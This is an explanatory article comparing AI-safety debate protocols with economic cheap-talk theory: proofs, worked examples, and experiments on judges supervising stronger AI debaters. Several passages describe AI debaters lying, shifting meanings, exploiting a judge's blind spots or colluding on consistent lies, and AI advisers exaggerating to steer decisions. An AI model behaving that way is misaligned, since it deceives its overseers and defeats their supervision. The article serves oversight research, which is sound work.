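# AI debate theorems and cheap-talk revelation theorems compared

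## Two ways of learning from experts who know more than you

AI debate theorems and cheap-talk revelation theorems are two families of mathematical results about learning the truth from better-informed parties who may lie. The debate theorems come from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. The cheap-talk theorems come from economics, where "cheap talk" means messages that are free to send and that the listener cannot check. In both, one party has to make a decision, and two others know more about it but may have reasons to mislead. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett, 2025) gives the example of a politician who hears from two economists about the national minimum wage, one who wants it raised and one who wants to avoid a raise.

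The politician could be stuck for either of two reasons. The politician may have all the relevant data but need a thousand years to work through them, which is the kind of problem complexity theorists study. Or the economists may have seen something, such as a confidential survey of employers, that the politician could not reconstruct by any amount of thinking, which is the kind of problem economic theorists study.

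In the complexity-theoretic version, the question is fully specified and its answer follows by computation, as in "How many prime numbers are there below 2¹⁰⁰?" The decision-maker is a *judge*, a limited algorithm or person who follows fixed rules. The informed parties are *debaters*, who have far more computing power and want only to win. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed such a game in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems. Both debaters see the question, state an answer and then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.

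In the economic version, the unknown is a fact about the world, which economists call the state. The *experts* observe the state and care about which action the *decision-maker* takes. The decision-maker reasons perfectly and knows what the experts want, but can't observe the state or check what the experts say. An expert's *bias* is the gap between the action the expert wants and the action that is best for the decision-maker. How well an expert does depends on how much the expert likes the action taken, since there is no debate to win or lose.

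A perfect reasoner would not need debaters to answer the prime-counting question, since it could count the primes itself. Debate does not help with a fact the judge cannot inspect. Irving and colleagues point out that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. Cheap talk is about hidden facts like this one.

### Easy, checkable and very hard questions

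Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size *n* of the question, such as its number of digits. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Testing whether a number is prime is in P. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A completed sudoku grid is such a proof. It may be hard to find, but anyone can quickly check the rows, columns and boxes.

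PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is counting the primes below 2ⁿ. An algorithm can test the numbers one at a time, reusing the same memory for each and keeping only a running total. It needs little memory even at *n* = 100, when there are about 10³⁰ numbers to test.

Irving and colleagues use complexity classes to describe which problems a judge can supervise. A polynomial-time judge working alone can settle problems in P. If a single speaker can give the judge a proof, the judge can settle problems in NP. With two opposed debaters playing optimally, the judge can settle all problems in PSPACE.

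Human judges are not algorithms with known code, and many questions put to them, such as whether a summary is fair, come down to human opinion. Theorists deal with this by adding an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question in one step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses the oracle to represent human judgement. The judge's instructions are an ordinary algorithm that sometimes asks the human a question, and a good protocol asks rarely. In the paper's example, two AI systems argue over a large software change, narrowing the argument until the human has to check only which version of a software library is in use, without having read the rest of the code.

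### What counts as playing well

The theorems describe what happens when the players play well, and "playing well" has several meanings. Rock-paper-scissors, with the loser giving the winner one point, is enough to show how most of them differ.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose among the three gestures with equal probability. The game is also *zero-sum*, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a *value*, the payoff each side can secure against best play, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors. Every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game yields the value, so we can know the payoffs without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach. In cheap-talk games, different equilibria can yield different payoffs.

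A *dominant strategy* is best whatever the other player does, and rock-paper-scissors has none. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player commits first and the other responds. If the leader in rock-paper-scissors must commit to a single gesture, the follower can always win, but the winning reply depends on that gesture. Debate protocols also differ in whether a debater's winning strategy depends on the opponent's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) contains a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy for each debater, so an honest debater doesn't need to know anything about the opponent. The paper contrasts this with the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, where every dishonest strategy loses to some reply, but that reply may depend on the dishonest strategy in complicated ways.

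Games with a hidden state need one more notion, because the decision-maker's best action depends on what she believes. A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* consists of strategies together with beliefs. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, sets out the conditions for the case of one expert:

- The expert sends only messages that are best for him, given how the decision-maker will react.
- After each message the decision-maker takes the best action given her beliefs.
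- Her beliefs follow Bayes' rule after every message that the expert sends in equilibrium.

Bayes' rule does not determine the decision-maker's beliefs after a message that should never occur in equilibrium, so the theorist may choose them. This choice matters a lot when there are two experts. An equilibrium is *fully revealing* if the decision-maker learns the state exactly from what she hears.

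### One expert with a small bias

The benchmark on the economic side is the case of a single expert, which Crawford and Sobel (1982) solved in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose a decision-maker must set the budget for a public project. The right budget, called the state, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. She loses the square of the distance between the budget she sets and the right one. The expert, an engineer, knows the right budget but prefers one that is higher by 1/20, which is his bias. He loses the square of the distance between the budget she sets and the one he prefers.

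If she took his reports at face value, he would never report honestly. Suppose the right budget is 0.40. Reporting that figure would get him a budget of 0.40 and a loss of 0.0025, while reporting 0.45 would get him the budget he wants. She knows this, so she might subtract 0.05 from whatever he says, but then he would add 0.10 to the right figure and still get 0.45. He therefore can't report the exact figure honestly and be believed.

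The engineer has a reason to lie only if he can exaggerate by a small enough amount. Suppose the right budget could only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. When it is 0, the engineer wants 0.05, but the smallest available exaggeration would get him 0.25, which is worse for him than 0, so he tells the truth. As Wolitzky notes, full revelation in such cases relies on the expert being unable to shade his report "just a bit", and it fails when the possible states are close enough together.

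With a continuous state, what survives is vagueness. The engineer reports only which interval the right budget lies in, and the decision-maker picks the midpoint. The intervals cannot be arbitrary, though. At a cut-off between two of them he must be indifferent between the two midpoints, or else he would misreport at states just to one side of it. His favourite budget at the cut-off *t* is *t* + *b*, where *b* is the bias, so that point must lie halfway between the midpoints. If the lower interval has length *L* and the upper one length *L*′, the midpoints are *t* − *L*/2 and *t* + *L*′/2, and halfway between them is *t* + (*L*′ − *L*)/4. Setting this equal to *t* + *b* gives

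*L*′ = *L* + 4*b*.

Each interval must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 1/5 here. Three intervals then have lengths *L*, *L* + 1/5 and *L* + 2/5, which add up to 1 when *L* = 2/15. The cut-offs are 2/15 and 7/15. Four intervals would need a total length of more than 1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5 = 6/5, but the total is only 1, so the expert can credibly report at most three intervals.

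Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992), in an article also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, computed the equilibria for this bias and found three, with one, two and three intervals. The average losses in the table follow from their cut-offs.

| Intervals | Cut-offs | Budgets chosen | Decision-maker's average loss | Expert's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 0.0833 | 0.0858 |
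| 2 | 2/5 | 1/5, 7/10 | 0.0233 | 0.0258 |
| 3 | 2/15, 7/15 | 1/15, 3/10, 11/15 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 |
| Full revelation (not an equilibrium) | – | the right budget | 0 | 0.0025 |

The last column shows that, before he learns the state, the engineer would also expect to do better if she could learn it exactly. His average loss would fall from 0.0184 to 0.0025, so he would gladly sign a binding promise to tell the truth. Without one, he will want to exaggerate as soon as he knows the right budget, and she knows this.

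For other biases, *N* intervals fit only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 1/100 allows seven intervals, and a bias of 1/4 or more allows only one, which conveys nothing.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form for a much wider class of preferences, provided that the expert's favourite action always exceeds the decision-maker's. Wolitzky's version of the argument shows why the number of intervals is finite. Take any two actions that the expert sometimes brings about, and find the state at which he is indifferent between them. His favourite action at that state lies between the two, and so does the decision-maker's, because she takes the lower action only for states below that point and the higher action only for states above it. Their favourites differ by at least some minimum amount, so the two actions differ by at least that much, and only finitely many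 such actions fit between 0 and 1. The original existence proof contained mistakes, but the theorem stands. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, gave a counterexample to some of the proof's statements and a corrected proof.

### Babbling

The top row of the table is a *babbling equilibrium*. The engineer's message is unrelated to the state, so the decision-maker is right to ignore it, and since she ignores it, he has no reason to send anything more informative. This reasoning does not depend on the size of the bias. Sobel (2007) stresses in *Signaling Games* that a babbling equilibrium exists even when the two have identical interests and every reason to communicate.

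With one expert and a one-dimensional action, the expert can convey information only if the two sides' interests overlap to some extent. Wolitzky notes that if the expert and the decision-maker are playing a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives both of them the same payoffs as babbling. Much the same happens when the expert ranks the actions identically in every state. Sobel's example is a job applicant who always wants the highest wage. Every applicant would send whichever message earned the most, so all of them would end up with the same wage.

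There is such overlap at a bias of 1/20, but babbling is still an equilibrium. Economists often discard implausible equilibria by restricting what the listener may believe after an unexpected message. Sobel explains that this fails for cheap talk because the expert can babble by sending every possible message at random, and then no message is unexpected.

Crawford and Sobel argued informally that people would settle on the most informative equilibrium. Wolitzky describes some later formal support from Chen, Kartik and Sobel, who keep an equilibrium only if an expert who sees the lowest possible state would not gain by proving it. When the right budget is 0, the engineer wants 0.05. He gets 1/2 under babbling and 1/5 with two intervals, so in both cases he would rather prove the state and get 0. With three intervals he gets 1/15, which is closer to 0.05 than 0 is, so he would not prove it.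 Only the three-interval equilibrium meets the condition. This is a reasonable argument for expecting informative talk, but it requires an assumption beyond equilibrium.

Babbling can also occur in debates. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) models two AI debaters who compete to convince a judge with costless messages. Even if the judge picks the best possible rule for reading the transcript, its error rate in the worst equilibrium is the same as with no debate, an outcome the paper identifies with babbling. The judge in Irving and colleagues' model avoids this outcome because the debate ends in a claim that the judge can check.

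### Why both theories now bear on AI oversight

People increasingly have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully assess. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda for the Alignment Project, a global research fund launched in 2025, draws on both debate theory and cheap-talk theory to address this problem. Its page *Computational Complexity Theory* ranks debate among the most promising candidates for supervising highly advanced systems, but says all existing protocols are insufficient in some way. The companion page, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, lists cheap talk among the tools for predicting what strategic AI systems will choose to reveal. It also connects the two literatures by asking under what assumptions debate protocols fail if the debaters have objectives of their own.

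In one experiment, language models in the expert's role revealed more than the economic model predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models a prompt containing the state, the bias and the payoffs. Instead of giving vague intervals, the models mostly reported the state plus their bias, an exaggeration that any decision-maker who knows the bias can subtract. On a scale where 0 is babbling and 1 is full revelation, their messages averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, against 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. (The average leaves out one model that often broke the required format.) Yet when the prompt included the number of intervals in that equilibrium, the reasoning models named a correct interval in between 20% and 99% of their messages, so they can play the equilibrium but don't by default. This result is only weak evidence that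 a system trained on the expert's payoff would be as informative, because training would reward whatever messages moved the decision-maker's action toward the one the expert prefers.

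## Debate between unlimited debaters decides every problem in PSPACE

Irving and colleagues introduce debate, a zero-sum game, with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

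A complete answer would cover every destination and every point for and against it. A debate is shorter because it follows a single line of argument, and a debater may not switch to another. If Alice drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, since Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. When both sides play well, each attacks the opponent's weakest point, so the outcome of one line is evidence about all the others. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching a professional Go game, who couldn't have found the moves but can count the score at the end.

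The formal version of the game replaces the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time. The question *q* has a yes-or-no answer, and Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". *H* reads the question and the debaters' statements, and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

### From one statement to many

If Alice makes one statement and Bob makes none, the game covers exactly the problems in NP. The answer is "yes" if there is some statement *x* that the judge accepts, which logicians write as

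∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1.

A completed sudoku grid is such an *x*.

Now let Bob reply. Suppose an engineer has a logic circuit with 1,000 gates and wants to know whether some circuit with at most 900 gates does the same job. Alice can show the judge a smaller circuit, but the judge can't test it on every input, since a circuit with 100 input wires has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Bob therefore names one input on which he says the two circuits differ, and the judge runs both circuits on it. If Alice's circuit is right, no reply by Bob works. If no smaller circuit does the job, then any circuit Alice shows must fail on some input, and Bob can name it. The answer is "yes" if Alice has a claim *x* that survives every reply *y*:

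∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Each further statement adds a "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula. Debates with a fixed number of statements correspond to the levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues match its lowest levels to ways of training AI. P corresponds to learning by copying human answers, and NP to learning from human ratings of the system's answers.

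"AI safety via debate" (Theorem 1) proves that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. The number of statements in the debate can grow polynomially with the size of the question.

### Counting primes by halving

One of their examples is counting primes. There are 25 primes up to 100, and 15 of them are below 50. Suppose Alice claims there are 26, and the judge can only add and test one number for primality. In each round, Alice must split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob names the half he says is wrong. If her two counts don't add up to her total, the judge rules against her at once.

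| Round | Alice's claim | Her split | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 primes in 1–100 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 15 and 10 | 51–100 |
| 2 | 11 in 51–100 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 6 and 4 | 76–100 |
| 3 | 5 in 76–100 | 3 in 76–88, 2 in 89–100 | 2 and 2 | 76–88 |
| 4 | 3 in 76–88 | 2 in 76–82, 1 in 83–88 | 1 and 1 | 76–82 |
| 5 | 2 in 76–82 | 1 in 76–79, 1 in 80–82 | 1 and 0 | 80–82 |
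| 6 | 1 in 80–82 | 1 in 80–81, 0 in 82 | 0 and 0 | 80–81 |
| 7 | 1 in 80–81 | 0 in 80, 1 in 81 | 0 and 0 | 81 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 81 is prime. The judge finds that 81 = 9 × 9 and rules for Bob. Alice could have placed the extra prime elsewhere, but at each halving at least one of her two counts had to be false, because two true counts cannot add up to a false total. Seven halvings are always enough to reach a single number, since 2⁷ = 128 is more than 100. If she had said 25, she could have given the true count for every range, and any challenge by Bob would have ended in a true claim about one number.

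A debate over how many primes lie below 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 rounds. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting them directly would need about 2⁵⁰ (roughly 10¹⁵) steps.

### Why debate reaches all of PSPACE

The same halving works on the running of any program. Suppose a program solves a problem in PSPACE with *m* bits of memory, including the bits that record its place in its own code. The contents of the memory determine everything the program does next, so if they ever repeated, the program would loop forever. There are only 2*ᵐ* possible contents, so the program must finish within 2*ᵐ* steps.

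Alice claims that the program gets from its starting memory to the answer "yes" within 2*ᵐ* steps. She writes down the memory's contents at the halfway point, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. After *m* rounds, only a single step is in dispute, and the judge checks it against the program's code. A program with 100 bits of memory can run for 10³⁰ steps, but the debate takes 100 rounds, and Alice writes 100 bits in each.

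If the program answers "yes", Alice wins by reporting the memory truthfully. Complexity theorists call this ability to win with a true claim *completeness*. If the program does not answer "yes", at least one half is false whatever midpoint Alice reports, and Bob can keep choosing a false half until the judge sees an impossible step. They call Bob's ability to defeat a false claim, however Alice defends it, *soundness*.

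Irving and colleagues' own proof takes two lines, because they rely on a textbook result about *quantified Boolean formulas*. These are formulas about true-or-false variables in which a "there is" or a "for every" governs each variable. An example is

∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* (*x* or *y*) and *z*.

One can read this as a game in which Alice sets *x* and *z*, Bob sets *y*, and Alice wants the formula to be true. She wins by setting both of her variables to true. In the formula ∃*x*₁ ∀*y*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*y*₂ (*x*₁ and *y*₁) or (*x*₂ and *y*₂), Bob wins by setting both of his variables to false. After the debaters have set all the variables, the judge only has to evaluate the formula.

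The textbook result is that an algorithm can turn any question in PSPACE into such a formula in polynomial time. Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 7*, derives it from the halving game. Write Ψ*ᵢ*(*C*, *D*) for the claim that the program gets from memory contents *C* to *D* within 2*ⁱ* steps. The obvious formula for it is "there is a midpoint *M* such that Ψ*ᵢ*₋₁(*C*, *M*) and Ψ*ᵢ*₋₁(*M*, *D*)". But this contains the shorter formula twice, so after *m* levels it would be about 2*ᵐ* symbols long. Bun's version gives the choice of half to Bob:

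There is an *M* such that, for every pair (*A*, *B*) that equals (*C*, *M*) or (*M*, *D*), Ψ*ᵢ*₋₁(*A*, *B*).

The shorter formula now appears only once. Each level adds a number of symbols proportional to *m*, and the whole formula has length of order *m*². With Bob's challenges, the judge has to check only one half at each level, whereas with Alice alone the judge would have to check both.

### Why it reaches no further

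Debates with polynomial-time judges cannot decide any problem outside PSPACE. For a debate of 100 one-bit statements, a program can work out who wins under optimal play by searching the tree of all possible debates. It runs the judge's algorithm on one complete debate, then backs up, changes the last statement and runs it again. Alice wins from a position where she moves if at least one continuation is a win for her, and from a position where Bob moves only if every continuation is.

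There are 2¹⁰⁰ complete debates, so the search takes a very long time. But it needs little memory, because it reuses the same space for each debate. At any moment it stores only the moves of the current debate, its position in the tree, and the scratch work for one run of the judge. The memory this takes is polynomial in the size of the question, so the problem is in PSPACE.

Both halves of the argument are much older than AI debate. In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) studied a theoretical computer called an alternating Turing machine, which can have several possible next steps at any point. In its "existential" states it accepts if at least one next step leads to acceptance, and in its "universal" states only if all of them do. *Favorite Theorems* (2006), a post on a complexity theory blog, describes the machine as a game in which one player picks the steps in existential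 states and the other picks them in universal states. Chandra and colleagues proved that alternating machines can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that ordinary machines can solve in polynomial memory. The alternating machine's time is roughly the square of the ordinary machine's memory, as in the debate above, where 100 bits of memory led to 100 rounds of 100 bits.

The theorem would be of little use if P equalled PSPACE, because the judge could then solve all these problems without debaters. Bun notes that this would also make P equal to NP, and thinks it unlikely.

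### What the proof needs

The proof needs debaters who know every answer. Bob could pick the false half only because he knew how many primes each range contains. In general the honest debater may have to simulate an exponential number of steps, a limitation that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) set out to remove. When debaters are weaker, a dishonest one can also make an argument whose flaw is very hard to find, which *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) calls the obfuscated arguments problem.

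It also requires a judge who never errs on the last step. A judge who mistook 81 for a prime would have declared Alice the winner. The result depends on one check, and a dishonest debater can strongly influence which one.

In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues tested debate with a fallible judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Given random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, which they could not fake. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. Debate helped this weak judge a great deal, but the liar still found its systematic errors. The successful lies mostly involved the digits 8 and 9, as when the liar passed off a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to a rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels,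 which stopped the honest player from showing a gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

Human judges also make systematic errors, such as belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. Irving and colleagues argue that debate works if the judge is good enough, but say that only experiments can show whether people are good enough.

The payoffs have to be zero-sum. If the debaters earned a bonus for agreeing, Bob might not challenge the 26. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but the people running the debate can't independently test honesty, so the debaters could collude on lies that sound consistent.

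Both sides also have to play optimally. If Bob had challenged 89–100 in round 3, he would have lost, because Alice's count for that range was true. One mistake in seven rounds is enough to let a false answer through. Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system will play optimally. They warn that during training, two debaters could learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. The method also requires debaters of about equal strength, so they propose using the same AI model for both.

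Finally, the halving argument works only if the program is deterministic. Suppose the question is what a typical run of 1,000 coin tosses looks like, and Alice reports 1,000 heads. Each toss could have come up heads, so Bob can't point to a false step. Irving and colleagues note that making the random numbers part of the question restores the theorem, but they doubt that real debaters could learn to play the resulting game.

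### An analogy, and a claim about lying

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They conclude only that, in theory, weak supervision need not limit what we can safely get from AI systems, so the limits may come from the systems' capacity and our ability to train them.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) cautions against taking the theorem to show that a human judge could supervise models that solve problems in PSPACE, a reading it calls "tempting". It argues that any theory of such supervision should put learning at its centre. This seems right, because the theorem describes the outcome when debaters already play optimally and gives no reason to think that training would produce such debaters.

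The case for debate between real systems rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The theorem supports the claim only partly, by guaranteeing that a false answer always has a refutation. Because nothing is hard for an unlimited debater, the theorem doesn't show whether a limited debater would find the refutation more easily than the lie. Irving and colleagues treat that as an empirical question to be settled for each setting.

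### How much of the debate the judge must read

Even a judge who only has to check one step may have to read a long transcript first. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of the transcript the judge can skip. They define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and transcript combined, to reach the right verdict. The judge may choose each bit based on the earlier ones, and the debaters may write as much as they like.

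Suppose first that a circuit of *s* gates computes the answer, where each gate produces one bit from two others. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then that gate's output and two inputs. The total is log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates.

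The same trick reduces how much the judge must read in any debate with a polynomial-time judge. The judge's verdict is a computation on the transcript, so after the debate Alice writes out that computation gate by gate and Bob points to an error. The judge then checks one gate instead of working out the verdict. Since the computation has polynomially many gates, the judge reads only O(log *n*) bits, or at most a constant times log *n*, where *n* is the size of the question. Debates of this kind can decide every problem in PSPACE.

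The exact class of problems decidable with O(log *n*) bits is PSPACE/poly, which is slightly larger than PSPACE. It contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory if it also receives an *advice string* of polynomial length. All questions of the same size get the same advice, and there may be no practical way to compute it.

Advice is needed because query complexity treats each question size separately, so the judge for 1,000-bit questions may have nothing in common with the judge for 1,001-bit questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that no other extra help is needed. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, can look at fewer than 2*ᵏ* different places across all possible debates. If *k* is O(log *n*), that number is polynomial. One can then cut the debate to polynomial length by leaving out rounds the judge never looks at,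 and write the judge's instructions as a table of polynomial size. With the table as advice, this is an ordinary debate of the kind PSPACE covers.

The same counting gives a lower limit on *k*. If the answer can depend on every bit of the question, the judge must be able to reach all *n* of them, so *k* must be at least about log *n*, which is 20 for a question of a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say a question of that size takes "around 20 queries" in practice, whatever the problem, but this is optimistic. If the judge's computation has *n*² gates, their formula gives about 43 queries, which is still a tiny part of the transcript.

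It would be very hard to prove that debate is much less efficient than this. A proof that some problem in NP requires log *n* + 6 bits would imply, by the formula log *s* + 3, that every circuit for that problem needs at least 8*n* gates. The best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is only about 5*n*.

In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) had already proved a seemingly stronger result. They showed that a judge who reads randomly chosen parts of a debate can decide any problem in PSPACE with a small chance of error, and that the number of bits the judge needs from the debate stays fixed however long the question is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that randomness barely helps, since a judge who may err a third of the time must still read at least log *n* − 3 bits. The two results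 are compatible because Condon and colleagues don't count the bits the judge reads from the question.

Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, limits the judge's memory instead. The judge has a fixed amount of memory and tosses a fixed number of coins, however long the question is, but can still referee debates about every problem in P. Alice reports what several reading heads see as they move along the question, and the judge secretly follows one of them. If there are four heads, the judge misses a false report about one of them with probability 3/4 in each round. When that happens, Bob can concede the round and start another, and after 17 rounds the chance that the judge has missed a false report in every round is below 1%.

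The logarithmic bound requires the debaters to know exactly how the judge computes a verdict, since Alice has to write out that computation and Bob has to find the error in it. Nobody can write out the circuit of a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems what happens when the judge is opaque, when the verdict depends on human values, and when the debaters themselves have limited computing power.

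## Cross-examination and honest debaters with limited computing time

Bob could refute the false prime count because each of Alice's claims had only one meaning, but claims in ordinary language often have several. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), describe how a team at OpenAI ran debates between people in late 2019, mostly on short but tricky physics questions. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. The team wanted non-expert judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

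The team concluded that free-form debates would not reach this target. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones to change the subject. The team then made each round focus on a single claim from the previous round, but dishonest debaters began to shift what their words meant.

In one debate, a debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If the opponent denied that the iceberg displaces more water, the debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone, which does sink lower. If the opponent denied that the tub overflows, the debater used it to mean the ice and the air together. No single meaning makes the whole argument work, but this is hard to explain to a judge within the limit of 250 characters per argument.

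Barnes and colleagues therefore introduced *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was just after making the claim. The copy has no record of the later debate, so its answers can't depend on which part of the argument is under attack. The honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy answers no, the honest debater attacks the step from the ice to the overflowing tub. If it answers yes, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg displaces more water. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

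A language model can be copied simply by running it again on the earlier part of the transcript. For people, the team suggested pairs of debaters in which one partner leaves the room and later answers the same question without having heard what was said in between, but they had not tested this. Their evidence that cross-examination helps in practice comes from a few examples, and the theoretical case is stronger.

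### Holding copies to a proof too long to write down

The halving argument also requires Alice's claims to be unambiguous. Alice could write down the program's whole memory at the halfway point because it held only 100 bits. If the memory is larger than the transcript, she can describe only part of it, and she can fill in the rest differently depending on which half Bob disputes. According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination removes this problem and extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

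Colouring a huge graph is one such problem. A graph is a set of points, some pairs of which are joined. A valid colouring gives each point one of three colours so that no two joined points match. Suppose the graph has 2¹⁰⁰ points, and a short program can check whether any given pair is joined. Alice claims that a valid colouring exists, but she can't write it down because it would be a list of 2¹⁰⁰ colours.

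Alice can cheat if she answers questions in the open. Suppose four of the points are all joined to one another, so three colours can't be enough. Bob names two of the four and asks for their colours. Alice says one is red and the other blue, and she could have said the same about any other pair.

Cross-examination stops this. The game goes as follows:

1. Alice claims that the graph has a valid colouring.
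2. Bob names two points that he says are joined and have the same colour.
3. The judge runs the program to check that they are joined. If they aren't, Bob loses.
4. The judge asks one copy of Alice for the colour of one point, and another copy for the colour of the other. Neither copy has heard Bob's challenge or the question to the other copy.
5. Alice wins if the colours differ.

If valid colourings exist, Alice can always win by having every copy answer from the same one, such as the first in alphabetical order. If none exists, the copies' answers still amount to one fixed colouring of the whole graph, because the copies are identical and each hears only the name of a point. That colouring must give the same colour to some pair of joined points, and Bob wins by naming them.

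Alice can still be caught if her copies answer at random. Each point has a most likely colour, which a copy gives at least a third of the time. These most likely colours also form a colouring, so two joined points must share one. Each time the judge asks two copies about those points, the answers match with probability at least 1/9. After 40 such pairs of questions, the chance that Alice has not been caught is below 1%. This assumes that the copies choose their answers independently. It also assumes that Bob knows how they tend to answer, which Barnes and colleagues justify by making the two debaters copies of the same system.

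The same game works for every problem in NEXP. The copies report entries in a huge table instead of colours, and the table records the proof and every step of checking it. Each entry depends on only a few others, so the judge can test the one that Bob names. Alice and Bob can also swap roles to settle whether a graph has no valid colouring, so NEXP is probably not the limit. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 list that includes debate with cross-examination, likewise gives only lower bounds on what each method can decide.

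Barnes and colleagues suspect that games of this kind have no equilibrium. Their analogy is rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where partners must make the same gesture but cannot agree on it in secret. If a team settles on a gesture, the other team can beat it. If the partners choose at random, they will sometimes differ and lose. A dishonest Alice is in the same position, because her copies must agree on a colouring that Bob can't predict. The NEXP argument avoids this problem by letting Bob respond to whatever Alice's copies would say. Two AI systems that learn at the same time might instead keep changing their strategies forever.

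### Limiting the honest debater but not the liar

Bob may need exponential time to find the badly coloured pair. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) keeps cross-examination but gives up the exponentially long proofs. It covers questions that a debater can answer by following known instructions for a polynomial number of steps, *T*. Some steps require a human judgement, which the paper models as an oracle. At these steps, a debater predicts what a person would say. Only the judge asks real people, so the number of human judgements is the number of times the judge consults the oracle.

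Their definition sets limits on the honest debaters' time, the judge's time and the number of human judgements. It also makes two demands on the outcome:

- If the right answer is "yes", an honest Alice wins with probability at least *c*, even against a Bob with unlimited computing time.
- If the right answer is "no", Alice wins with probability at most *s* against an honest Bob, even if her own computing time is unlimited.

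Here *c* must be more than 1/2 and *s* less than 1/2. Debate is *doubly efficient* if honest debaters need only polynomial time and the judge needs far less time and only a few human judgements, ideally a fixed number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as a formal version of the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying, an idea the PSPACE theorem could not express.

Three of their theorems give the following bounds, where *S* is the memory the instructions need and *l* is the length of a question to a person. *K* measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in human judgement.

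| Theorem | Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | People's answers are fixed | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | O(1) |
| 5.3 | The same, with cross-examination | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) |
| 6.2 | People's answers vary, with cross-examination | O(*K*²*T* log *T*) | O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) | O(*K*²) |

O(1) means a number that does not grow with *T*. The honest side always wins in the first two theorems and wins with probability at least 3/5 in the third.

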